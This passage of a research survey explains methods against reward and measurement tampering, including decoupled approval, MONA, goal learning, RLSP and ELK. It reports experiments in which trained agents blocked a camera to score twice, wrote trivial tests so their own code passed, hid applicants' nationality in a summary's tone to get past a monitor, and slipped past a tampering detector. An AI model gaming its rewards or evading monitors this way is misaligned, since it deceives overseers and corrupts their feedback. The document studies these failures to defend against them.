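|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 |
| Work | Tamper | 0 |
| Tamper | Work | 11 |
| Tamper | Tamper | 10 |

An agent that always asks about the action it takes gets a 1 for working and a 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. If a decoupled agent tampers half the time, its questions about working get an average of 6 and its questions about tampering get an average of 5. The difference is 1, the same as with honest feedback. If the agent tampers with probability p, the averages are 1 + 10p and 10p, which also differ by 1.

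The result holds only on average. A single update can still reinforce tampering with a score of 10, but if both actions are equally common, an update that reinforces working with a score of 11 is just as likely. The supervisor only has to approve more of working than of tampering, and doesn't have to recognise tampering or penalise it.

Uesato and colleagues also give a version for Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action. The agent asks about some actions more often than others, so the algorithm has to correct for how often it updates each estimate. Without this correction, it can converge on tampering even with the same feedback. The learning algorithm therefore affects what an agent is trained to pursue, as the feedback does.

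### A test with movable blocks

Uesato and colleagues tested these agents in REALab, Kumar and colleagues' simulator, which stores feedback as the distance between two blocks that the agent can push. The agent sees a 3D room in first person and collects apples. Small apples are worth 1 each, and a large apple worth 10 lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first.

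Instead of people, the approval came from a neural network that had learned the value of each action from the true rewards. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback differed by more than 10 at any point. They averaged the results for most agents over two training runs and 5,000 episodes:

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
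| Standard RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard RL with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| RL with secure access to the true reward | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is a fair estimate of how often an agent disturbs them by accident. The decoupled policy-gradient agent disturbed them no more often than that.

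Most of the improvement over standard RL came before decoupling was added. The approval agents that asked about their own actions were already myopic, so they had no reason to look for blocks to move. They collected apples until they came across a block, threw it to get high feedback, and went back to collecting apples. Decoupling removed the gain from these chance opportunities. How much myopia and decoupling each contribute will depend on how often an agent encounters such opportunities during its task.

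The tampering detector was another neural network, trained on labelled examples of episodes with and without tampering. A standard agent received a penalty based on the detector's estimated probability of tampering, and the episode ended if that probability passed 50%. The detector caught all of the tampering by a separate standard agent that had not trained against it. But the agent that trained against it learned to spin between the two blocks and move each one a little at a time. In 46% of episodes, this agent tampered without triggering the cutoff.

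The detector did help an agent with secure rewards, reducing its tampering from 6% to 2%. Uesato and colleagues therefore suggest combining detectors with a method that removes the incentive to tamper. Developers could instead use the detector only after training, to decide whether to deploy the agent, but this fails if the agent has already learned to evade the detector.

These results date from 2020 and come from one simulator. The approval network was trained on true rewards, which a real designer would not have, so the experiment shows that tampering need not spoil good approval, but not that people can provide it. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) groups decoupled approval with other methods, including planning with the current reward function and learning from the reward function that would have resulted without the agent's influence. Each of these methods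 can be understood as counting only some of the causal routes by which an action affects the agent's score.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, concentrates on tampering that takes several steps. A MONA agent chooses the action that maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. Rewards from later steps play no part in training the current one. The agent can still follow a long plan, but only if the overseer sees the point of each step.

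*MONA* reports a test in a 4-by-4 grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The agent should push one box into the hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera's view with one box, push the other into the hole undetected, and then push in the first as well. Each box pushed in earns an observed reward of 1, and each step costs 0.01, for up to 50 steps. If the intended solution takes 10 steps and the hack takes 25, their observed returns are 0.90 and 1.75. The intended reward is +1 for the first box and −1 for the second, so the hack's intended return is 0 before step costs.

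The approval came from the value function of a policy that does the task properly. Pushing a box in front of the camera earns no immediate reward and doesn't bring that policy closer to its goal, so a MONA agent gains nothing from it. An ordinary agent learns to do it because it leads to the second box's reward many steps later.

Both methods behaved as expected when the researchers trained neural networks with each one. In the released data, the ordinary agents blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of episodes, and did the task properly in 7.7%. The MONA agents never hacked and did the task properly in 99.9%. In another experiment, the researchers started with a network that always hacked, and training it with MONA led it to do the task properly. MONA therefore does more than keep agents from discovering the hack.

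They also varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised (its horizon) and added random errors to the approval. Agents with longer horizons hacked more often. When the approval was poor, an agent that looked only one step ahead often failed at the task and needed a longer horizon to succeed. Even with large errors, some horizons gave good results without hacking, but designers would have to find one without being able to recognise the hack.

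### Language models that write their own tests

The researchers also applied MONA to a language model that first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. Ordinary training taught the model to make its own evaluation easy. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote a function that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model was scored the same way but did not learn to write easy tests to help itself in the later step. Its observed reward was lower, but it did better on held-out tests.

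In another experiment, a model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. Training rewarded decisions that matched the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. Cash flow predicted the right answer only 70% of the time, so a model that ignored nationality could earn an average reward of at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary model exceeded this by describing applicants of one nationality in a more negative tone. The MONA model scored close to 0.4, and changing the nationality on an application had little effect on its decisions.

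This protection disappeared when the researchers based the approval on outcomes. They gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model, had it make the loan decision, and used the result as the approval for the summary. The model being trained soon learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the fixed copy. The overseer therefore has to *predict* whether an action will help, rather than try it out and reward whatever works. *MONA* describes a range of ways to produce approval. The safest is to ask whether the action would help the overseer finish the task themselves. The least safe is to play out the whole episode and reward the final result, which is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

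### The cost in capability

An agent trained this way can't learn a good strategy that its overseer doesn't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake and later recognised as excellent. An overseer would probably have given that move low approval. MONA agents can still surpass their overseers to some extent. If the approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do from each state, the agent will do at least as well as the expert, because it can take the best action at each step. If someone can supply approval that reflects perfect play, the agent will play perfectly too.

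*MONA* advised against using the method on the systems of early 2025, because developers could still find and fix most reward hacking. Some safety researchers have questioned in online discussions whether the method will be worthwhile later. They argue that if developers can see the hacking, they can fix each case, and if they can't, they have little reason to accept a weaker agent. Supporters reply that developers who fix one case at a time may never notice that long-horizon training is causing all of them.

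There is little independent evidence so far. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) reran the simplest version of the camera experiment, but took the neural-network figures of 91.5% and 0% from the original researchers' data instead of retraining those agents. Heath then replaced the ideal approval with a learned one. One small model predicted how likely an action was to lead to the intended behaviour, another predicted how likely it was to lead to hacking, and the approval was the difference between the two predictions.

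The best of these agents never hacked, but did the task properly in only 11.9% of episodes. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. Most of Heath's results also come from a single run. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to hack. The experiment does not show whether longer training would have taught the agent to do the task or to block the camera.

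### Where the protection ends

Decoupled approval relies on tampering having the same effect on every answer. Suppose that in the earlier example, tampering adds 10 only to answers about tampering. An assistant might do this by persuading its user that persuasion is good. Answers about working now average 1, while answers about tampering average 10p, where p is the probability that the agent tampers. Training favours working if p is below 10% and tampering if it is above.

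An ordinary agent would learn to tamper at any value of p, so decoupling still helps if tampering starts out rare. Uesato and colleagues suspect that something like this explains why their agents did well in REALab, where the assumption of equal effects doesn't strictly hold, but they leave a proof to future work. The threshold falls as the gain from tampering grows. If tampering added 1,000 instead of 10, training would favour it once p passed 0.1%.

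All approval methods need an evaluator who can tell which actions will turn out well. Decoupling makes this harder, because the evaluator has to judge actions that the agent didn't take and whose effects nobody has seen. People would struggle to say whether a robot should turn one of its joints by two degrees. They could more easily judge an instruction such as "fetch the cup", but a larger action like this may include smaller ones that tamper with the feedback.

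MONA faces the same problem, because it removes only the incentive for hacks that need more than one step. In the programming experiment, the model could have written code in a single step that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. It could also have tried to mislead the overseer about the value of its actions. *MONA* therefore recommends making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. This could severely restrict a very capable agent that can do a lot in one step, and nobody knows how small the steps would have to be.

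Myopic training also doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour. An agent may carry out the first part of a hack because it looks useful for some other reason, and then need only one more step to benefit. A language model could also hack because of goals or habits it picked up in earlier training, even though MONA doesn't reward it for planning to.

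## Goals about the world instead of sense data

An agent that wanted a real apricot on the plate would have no use for a fake one, or for control of the reward button. Designers can't give it that goal directly, because training affects the agent only through its inputs. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, describes a teacher who shows an AI strawberries and other objects through a webcam. The teacher uses "strawberry" to mean the fruit that causes the image, but the AI may learn that it means a certain arrangement of pixels. The AI could then reach its goal by putting a picture of a strawberry in front of the webcam. Yudkowsky calls a goal about the fruit *causal* and a goal about the pixels *sensory*.

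To demonstrate a solution, someone would need an algorithm that has a causal model of its environment, can learn concepts at any level of that model (including sense data), and can pursue a goal it has learned. The algorithm must also be able to fool its own senses or make fake strawberries, and still pursue only real ones. An agent that could do neither would behave the same way whichever concept it had learned.

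Arbital proposes a toy version of the problem in which variables E₁ to Eₙ describe the environment, and E₁ is 1 when there is an apricot on the plate. At first the designers restrict the agent's actions, for example by clipping its outputs to between 0 and 0.5. Within that range the agent can affect only some of the variables, and the reward always equals E₁. The designers then widen the range, which lets the agent change variables that used to stay at 0. Some values of these variables produce reward more easily than apricots do. Ordinary training would presumably teach the agent to produce apricots first and use the shortcuts later. In a solution, the agent would use its new abilities to produce apricots more effectively, so switching off its learning after the first phase doesn't count.

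### Why more sensors don't settle it

Taylor and colleagues (2016) discuss an AI meant to make sure there is food in a room. The designers put various objects on a scale in front of a camera, and people label the readings as food or not food. Suppose the AI can make an object that weighs as much as a sandwich and looks like one from where the camera and the people are. As with the apricot and the button press, the training data then fit both "put food in the room" and "make the camera, the scale and the people report food".

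Adding a sensor makes the data harder to fake, which may be enough against an agent of limited ability. But the new sensor is also one more thing that must report food, so both goals still fit all the data. A channel that reports whether anyone has interfered with the reward has the same problem, because it is just another signal once the agent can interfere with it too. Taylor and colleagues therefore want the agent to learn a goal under which fooling every sensor at once would score badly, even if the agent found a way to do it.

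Arbital suggests two approaches. Designers could try to identify E₁ as a hidden cause of the data while the agent is passive and can't yet disturb the signals. Or they could teach the agent not to tamper by repeatedly expanding its options while an extra signal marks every fake way of getting reward, then turning that signal off to see whether the agent had learned the general lesson. Yudkowsky thinks the second method is much easier to try, but worries that it might teach only a narrow prohibition. If someone else started interfering with the reward button, an agent that had identified apricots as its goal should keep producing them, but one that had learned only not to interfere with the button might stop.

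An agent could also keep both interpretations and ask a person when the two disagree. Taylor and colleagues describe a family of learning methods called KWIK, for "knows what it knows", that does roughly this. A KWIK learner answers only when all of its remaining hypotheses agree, and otherwise asks for a label. Under certain conditions, it makes no serious errors and asks only a limited number of questions. However, efficient versions existed in 2016 only for simple sets of hypotheses, and the guarantees require one of the hypotheses to be right. The person who answers must also be able to tell a fake sandwich from a real one.

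### Judging plans by the present goal

Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* distinguishes standard reinforcement learners, which predict the reward they will receive, from *observation-utility agents*, which Daniel Dewey described in 2011. An observation-utility agent uses its current utility function to score the predicted outcome of each plan. This removes the agent's reason to replace that function, as does planning with the current reward function in the rocks-and-diamonds grid. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) remark that a reinforcement learner keeps working against each defence its designers add, whereas the observation-utility design removes the problem.

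Such an agent may still tape a photograph over its camera if its utility function takes observations as input. Suppose designers train a neural network to distinguish video of successful bridge-building from everything else, and the agent uses this network as its utility function. Playing a video of bridge-building in front of the camera then scores as well as building a bridge. The designers can add training examples of television sets in front of cameras, labeled as failures, but they would have to think of every trick in advance, and the agent may keep learning after the network is fixed.

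Demski then considers an agent that learns a model of the world purely by predicting its observations. A separate classifier learns to recognise bridge-building from the state of this model rather than from the images. The model represents a television showing a bridge differently from a real bridge, so the agent might reject even tricks that nobody had labelled. This is close to Hibbard's belief-based rewards, except that the agent learns the goal from examples.

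The remaining flaw is in the labels. People chose them, and a good model of the world includes those people. The classifier might therefore learn that a bridge is whatever people labelled as a bridge when they trained this system. Suppose people mislabel 10 of 1,000 examples. The intended concept fits 990 labels, while the concept about labelling fits all 1,000. If people make no mistakes, both concepts fit equally well. More examples can't favour the intended concept, because the concept about labelling fits any label people give.

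As a tentative remedy, Demski suggests that people judge the hypotheses as well as the examples, perhaps by classifying made-up situations. For example, a bridge in an imaginary world without people is still a bridge, even though nobody there has labelled it. For this to work, the system would have to explain its learned model in terms people understand, which is itself a hard problem.

A goal that refers to people's wishes also gives the agent a reason to change those wishes, as with the assistant that got its user addicted to games. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a drug that makes people care only about taking it.

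### When the model of the world changes

Goals about sense data have the advantage of keeping their meaning however much an agent learns about the world, because its camera still produces the same kind of image. A goal about the world depends on the agent's *ontology*, the set of things and states its model contains, and a better model may contain different ones. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls the problem this change creates an ontological crisis. Suppose an agent has learned classical physics, and its goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its designers specified through the movement of atoms. If the agent replaces classical physics with quantum mechanics, its new model may have no clearly defined atoms, and the agent then can't work out how well it is meeting its goal.

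Defining the agent's goal over its observations would avoid the ontological crisis, but it would again give the agent a reason to tamper with those observations. De Blanc therefore tries to translate the old goal into the new ontology.

His example is an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four squares, and wants to stand on the one at the right end. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc looks for a matrix φ that turns each new square into a probability for each old one, and a matrix ψ that translates in the other direction. For each action, let T_old and T_new be the matrices that say where the agent goes next in each model. Let A_old and A_new give what it sees in each square. A good translation should make

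ψ · T_old · φ ≈ T_new and A_old · φ ≈ A_new,

and the same with the two models exchanged. In words, the agent should be able to translate its position into the old model, predict what happens there, and translate the prediction back without losing much. A search program minimised the total mismatch, starting from random values. The best φ from ten runs was:

| | New square 1 | New square 2 | New square 3 | New square 4 | New square 5 |
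|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Old square 1** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Old square 2** | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| **Old square 3** | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| **Old square 4** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old goal gave a utility of 1 to old square 4 and 0 to the others. φ translates this into a utility of 1 for new square 5 and 0 for the rest, so the agent walks to the right end, as one would hope. If the goal had been to stand on old square 3, the agent would now prefer new square 4 and give the middle square a value of 0.496. This result is harder to judge, because the corridor doesn't determine what the designers would have wanted.

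Even the best translation predicts poorly in the middle of the corridor. An agent that moves right from new square 3 ends up on new square 4, but translating into the old model and back gives that outcome a probability of only about 36%, and gives the right end about 50%. The goal still carried over because the right end looks different from everywhere else in both models. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and it doesn't cover an agent whose sensors change.

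An agent using Demski's classifier can instead respond to a change of model by keeping the original labelled examples, describing them in terms of the new model, and retraining the classifier. This avoids translation but again leaves doubt about what the labels refer to.

### Values about hidden things

People's values also depend on their ontologies. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* starts by observing that people mostly care about *latent variables*, which they infer rather than observe directly. For example, a person may want a stranger they will never meet to be happy. They care about the stranger's actual happiness, not their own belief about it, and they may never find out whether the stranger is happy. If nothing they do affects the stranger, their choices can't reveal this preference.

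Suppose an AI shows someone pictures from different possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In one world there is a genocide in a remote country, but none of the pictures shows it, so the person ranks that world as highly as an otherwise identical peaceful one. The person gives low ranks to worlds whose pictures show mass graves. The AI may conclude that the person wants atrocities to stay hidden. It would then have learned to improve the person's estimate of how good the world is, which is the same failure as optimising for an evaluator who sees only a log file.

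Wentworth argues that having the AI optimise the true value instead of the estimate may not solve the problem, because the true value may not be well defined outside the person's own model. Suppose someone values the happiness of ghosts. The AI can use the person's model, which includes ghosts, and make bad predictions, or it can use its own better model, which has no ghosts. Wentworth accepts that many concepts do correspond to something in the world. Even an AI with a very different model would notice that trees form a pattern, since examining one tree reveals something about the others. The unsolved problem is how to tell when a variable in one model corresponds to something in another, and what it corresponds to.

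Demski's follow-up to *The Pointers Problem* uses depression as an example. People often speak of depression as a single hidden condition that causes low mood, poor sleep and so on, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. Suppose people couldn't grasp this second view but wanted to get rid of depression, and an AI understood all the links between the problems but had no variable for depression in its model. Its treatment cures a patient's poor sleep and low energy but leaves the low mood. In the people's model, the patient either still has depression or doesn't, but the AI's model includes only the separate problems, so it doesn't determine which is true.

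The AI could convince people that depression was cured, which would be a form of tampering. It could also adopt people's cruder model of depression, but then it would treat patients less well than it could. Wentworth suggests translating between the two models as faithfully as possible. Demski objects that there may be no good translation, and that an AI should then fail gracefully instead of using the least bad one. Demski would have the AI act on models that people believe, by their own standards, track what they care about. For example, a patient might trust a leading psychiatrist more than themselves to judge how depressed they are, without understanding the psychiatrist's theory. The AI's target would then depend on whom people trust, so this helps only if the AI can't win that trust by deception.

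### What an arranged room reveals

All of these proposals need people to specify or label something. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, point to information that is available before anyone gives feedback. People who have been living in a room have already arranged it to suit themselves. A robot that finds an unbroken vase in the middle of a busy room can infer that its owner, Alice, has been walking around it.

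The method, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features of the state, such as the number of broken vases. The weights θ are unknown. The robot sees only the state s₀ in which it starts. It assumes that Alice acted for m steps before that, and considers every history that could have led to s₀:

P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(s₋ₘ) · ∏ₖ π(aₖ | sₖ, θ) · T(sₖ₊₁ | sₖ, aₖ).

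The sum runs over all histories of states and actions that end in s₀, and the product runs over the steps k from −m to −1. T gives the probability of each transition, and π is a model of how Alice would act if her weights were θ. In this model she nearly always takes the best action when it is much better than the others, and chooses almost at random when all the actions are about equally good. The robot looks for the weights that make s₀ most probable, allowing for its prior beliefs about them.

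A simplified calculation shows why an intact vase is evidence that Alice cares about it. Suppose she has crossed the room ten times. If she doesn't care about the vase, she walks into it on half of her crossings, and the chance that it is still intact is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If she does care, she knocks it over by accident on 1% of her crossings, and the chance is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. An intact vase is therefore more than 900 times as likely if she cares. The robot learns little from the carpet in the same room, because it would look the same whether or not Alice walked on it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), which treats the initial state as one of many kinds of human choice that a robot can learn from, describes a case where a carpet is informative. If the carpet is pristine even though people could cross it to reach the goal, they must have been avoiding it.

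### Results in small grids

Shah and colleagues built several small grids in which the stated reward left something out. The robot combined the reward it inferred with the stated one, using a weight that the researchers tuned. They compared it with a robot that followed only the stated reward, one that also avoided any change to the features of the starting state, and one that avoided making other states harder to reach:

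| Task | Stated reward only | Avoids any change | Keeps states reachable | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a door without breaking a vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| The same, with a moving toy train that the robot could also break | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Harvest apples, with no stated reward | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Keep the train supplied with batteries, when the stated reward includes this | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
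| The same, when the stated reward mentions only the door | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Avoid a vase that lay far from Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The robot that avoided any change broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays in the same place. RLSP put no weight on the train's position, since the train moves regardless of what Alice wants. In the apple grid, the basket had started empty and now held two apples, so RLSP inferred that Alice wanted apples there and picked more.

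RLSP failed with the distant vase when the robot knew where Alice had started, because she would not have gone near the vase whether or not she cared about it. When the robot didn't know her starting state and treated every possible one as equally likely, it also considered routes on which she would have met the vase, so it avoided the vase.

The robot must also assume how long Alice has been acting. If the assumed time is too short, the robot learns little, because one or two steps could serve many goals. If it is too long, the robot still learns what to leave alone, but it may miss what she wants done. For example, if Alice has picked two apples and the robot assumes she has had 100 steps, it will infer that she doesn't care much about apples.

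These grids were deliberately simple. The robot knew exactly how its environment worked, and the researchers chose the features by hand. The inferred reward tends to favour leaving everything as it is, which conflicts with almost any new task. A robot that infers tasks, on the other hand, may carry those out instead of the one Alice gave it.

### From one snapshot to a skill

Listing every possible past is impossible outside a small grid. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, instead train neural networks to run time backwards. One network guesses the action that led to a state, and another guesses the state before that action. The algorithm, Deep RLSP, then repeats three steps:

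1. It simulates backwards from the observed state and adds up the features along the way.
2. It starts from where those simulations ended and simulates forwards, acting as someone with the current weights θ would.
3. It moves θ towards the features of the backward simulations and away from those of the forward ones.

If the current weights reward breaking vases, the forward simulation breaks the vase that the backward simulation left intact, and the update corrects the weights. Another network learns the features from recorded experience. It can't learn them from the observed state alone, because a flexible enough model would just learn to reward that exact state.

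Lindner and colleagues tested this on simulated robots. They trained a policy on the true reward, gave Deep RLSP one or more states from its behaviour, and measured how much true reward the result could earn. They also tried a simpler method that just rewards resemblance to the observed states. The figures are averages over three runs:

| Task | Policy trained on true reward | Deep RLSP, 1 state | Deep RLSP, 10 states | Resemblance, 1 state | Resemblance, 10 states |
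|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pendulum | 1,000 | 303 | 335 | 6 | 3 |
| Two-legged "cheetah" runs forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,917 | 6,466 | 6,245 |
| Cheetah runs backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 7,917 | 12,443 | 12,829 |
| One-legged "hopper", with a penalty for falling | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,998 | 2,537 | 3,103 |

The results varied widely between runs, and the simpler method often did as well or better. A snapshot of a running robot includes the speed of its joints, so it nearly specifies the task by itself. The hopper also fell over often. In the standard version of its task, where a fall ends the episode, Deep RLSP scored below 75 out of a possible 3,274 or so.

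The full method did better on less obvious skills. From a single state, it learned to balance the cheetah on its front leg, though the cheetah sometimes dropped back to its feet or fell over. None of the simpler methods came close to doing this. Leaping was harder, and the method needed 50 states to match the original fairly well. The researchers judged these skills by watching videos, because there was no true reward to measure and their attempt at a numerical comparison was inconclusive.

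### Staged rooms and other causes

The likelihood formula assumes that one person, acting fairly sensibly, caused everything in the state that the environment didn't. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he has been too busy to clean it, so its state reveals little about how clean he would like it to be. Real rooms also have several users who work around each other, and the method treats the combined result as what one person wanted. Shah and colleagues point out that people benefit from some things that nobody arranged. People need oxygen in the atmosphere, but they didn't put it there, so RLSP wouldn't infer that they want to keep it.

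People also aren't always good at getting what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies how to infer the preferences of someone who is still learning to act well, using their actions over time as they improve. A single snapshot of the environment can't show whether an odd arrangement is a preference or a beginner's mistake.

Somebody may also have staged the room. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an estate agent put the vase there this morning, in which case it would be intact whatever Alice wants. The chance of finding an intact vase becomes 0.9 × 90% + 10%, or about 91%, if she cares, and just over 10% if she doesn't. The evidence that favoured caring by more than 900 to 1 now favours it by about 9 to 1, and the ratio can never exceed 10 to 1, however long a history the robot assumes. A robot that ignores the possibility of staging will be far too confident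 that Alice cares. It can't learn how likely staging is from the vase, so the designers have to supply that knowledge, as they do with corrupted rewards.

Unlike a reward signal, the starting state exists before the robot acts, so the robot can't tamper with it. This protection lasts only while the robot uses the original snapshot. If it infers Alice's preferences again a month later, the room will also reflect what the robot has done, and the formula will attribute all of it to Alice. If the robot had wrongly stacked the chairs, it would then treat the stacked chairs as evidence that she likes them that way.

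The robot also needs accurate information about the state of the room. Shah and colleagues give their robot the true state, and Lindner and colleagues assume that its observations contain all the relevant information. They suggest that a robot with a partial view could infer the hidden state from its history of observations. The robot would then depend on the accuracy of that inference, as belief-based rewards do.

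## Detecting fooled sensors from what a model knows

To predict what a camera will show after someone has tampered with it, a model has to take the tampering into account. It may therefore contain information about what is really happening that the camera doesn't show. In the Alignment Research Center report *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a model to report such information. The problem is usually called ELK.

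### The diamond and the camera

Their example is the SmartVault, a building that holds a diamond and is full of sensors and machinery for stopping robbers. An AI system runs it as follows:

1. A trained predictor takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video it expects to follow.
2. Another model, trained on human judgements, scores how good that video looks.
3. The system searches through many sequences of actions and carries out the one with the best score.

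Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might protect the diamond, while another lets a robber take it and makes the camera keep showing it. Both get the same score. More cameras would make tampering harder, but the system would still be searching for plans that fool all of them.

Christiano and colleagues would rather ask the predictor whether the diamond is still there. They give it a second output, the *reporter*, which answers questions using the same internal computation that produces the video. People can train the reporter only on situations they understand, such as videos in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious.

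At least two kinds of reporter would answer all of those questions correctly. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's internal picture into an answer. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer. If a robber takes the diamond and leaves perfect fake footage, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe. As with Demski's bridge classifier, the training examples can't separate the two, and any labelling mistakes favour the human simulator.

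### Labels from the person who tampered

One proposed fix is to have a trusted person run the vault and try to fool other people. This operator knows what they did, so they can correctly label scenes that would fool an observer.

Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could think of. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42, and uses flaw 9. An observer checks for flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that imitates the observer gives a wrong answer, so training will push it towards a better strategy than imitation.

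The counterexample is a reporter that imitates a far more thorough observer who checks for all 100 flaws. This reporter does as well in training as the direct translator, because a human operator can exploit only flaws that a person could think of. Later, the AI might exploit a fact about transistors that nobody knows. Even the thorough observer would see nothing wrong, so the reporter would answer that the diamond is safe, although the predictor had accounted for the attack.

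Christiano and colleagues test a series of other proposals in the same way and find a counterexample to almost every one. One proposal is to have AI assistants teach the operator more, but the predictor may have learned things that would take far more work to explain than to learn. Christiano and colleagues want a method that would still work on systems much more capable than people, so they reject any method that fails in a plausible case, without trying to show that such failures are likely.

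The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal from a contest the group ran. The proposal rewards reporters for giving different answers in two worlds with identical footage, one where the diamond is safe and one where it isn't. A human simulator gives the same answer in both worlds. But this reward alone doesn't ensure that a reporter's answers are about the diamond.

### Trusted and untrusted measurements

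Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, turned a narrower version of the problem into an experiment. Measurement tampering is a kind of input tampering that fools several measurements at once, so that they all indicate success. Each example in their data has a text x that describes what happened, several yes-or-no measurements m₁, …, mₖ, and a true outcome y. The examples come in two sets:

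- In the *trusted set*, every measurement matches the true outcome.
- In the *untrusted set*, all the measurements may be positive although the outcome didn't happen.

An untrusted example whose measurements are all positive is a *real positive* if the outcome happened and a *fake positive* if it didn't. Developers might have data like this if they first trained an AI to imitate people, whose actions they understand, and then used reinforcement learning to get better results through actions they no longer understand.

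The researchers start with a language model that can predict the measurements, and try to turn it into a classifier that scores real positives above fake ones. They can't use any true outcomes from the untrusted set to train it. They grade the classifier by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen real positive scores higher than a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1.

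### The vault in Python

Each example in the simplest dataset is a short computer program that creates a vault, which is a list containing a Diamond object. Code belonging to a "protector" and then a "robber" changes the vault or the functions around it. Finally, the program measures the highest shine and hardness of anything in the vault, both of which are 5 for a diamond, and prints the vault's contents. The diamond is safe if the list still contains a Diamond object.

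| What the program does | Shine is 5 | Hardness is 5 | Printout includes "Diamond" | Diamond in the vault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody does anything | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The robber takes the diamond | No | No | No | No |
| The protector adds shiny glass and the robber takes the glass | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The protector adds a hard rock and rewrites the shine and printing functions, and the robber takes the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

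The last program is a fake positive. The rock is as hard as a diamond, the new shine function always returns 5, and the new printing function always shows a diamond. If the protector had left the printing function alone, the measurements would have disagreed.

Roger and colleagues wrote 29 easy templates for these actions and 76 harder ones. The easy templates never produce a fake positive, and the trusted programs use only these. Each version of the training data has 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones. Of the untrusted programs, 40% are real positives, 10% are fake positives, 35% have only negative measurements, and 15% have measurements that disagree.

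### Finding fakes without labelled examples

Each technique starts from the same model, which has learned to predict each measurement and whether all of them will be positive. The model's internal state when it makes this last prediction is a long list of numbers called an embedding. A *probe* is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of those numbers.

*Probing for evidence of tampering* makes use of failed attempts. A program that fools two measurements but not the third leaves a contradiction, which in the vault data is a strong sign of tampering. The procedure is:

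1. Collect the untrusted examples whose measurements disagree, about 3,000 of them in the vault data.
2. Collect the trusted examples, which contain no tampering.
3. Train a probe to tell these two groups apart.
4. Apply the probe to the untrusted examples whose measurements are all positive, and treat those that resemble the failed attempts as fakes.

This works if a successful attempt looks like a failed one inside the model.

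*Probing after concept erasure*, or PACE, deals with a probe that learns the wrong thing. In the trusted set, "the diamond is there" and "all the measurements are positive" are always true together, so a probe trained there may learn either. PACE first removes the information about the measurements. Let d be the average embedding of untrusted examples with all-positive measurements, minus the average embedding of the other untrusted examples. Let n = d/‖d‖, which has the same direction and a length of 1. PACE replaces each embedding z with

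π(z) = z − ⟨z, n⟩ n,

where ⟨z, n⟩ is how far z extends in the direction n. It then trains a probe on the trusted set as before.

A simplified case shows how this could separate the fakes. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, the first being 1 if all the measurements will be positive and the second being 1 if the diamond is there. A real positive is then (1, 1), a fake positive is (1, 0), and everything else is (0, 0). The vault data has four real positives for every fake one, so d is (1, 0.8). After PACE removes that direction, every example lies on a single line, with real positives at 0.16, negatives at 0 and fake positives at −0.62. The trusted set contains only real positives and negatives, so the probe learns that higher values indicate real positives, and it ranks the fakes lowest even though none were in its training data.

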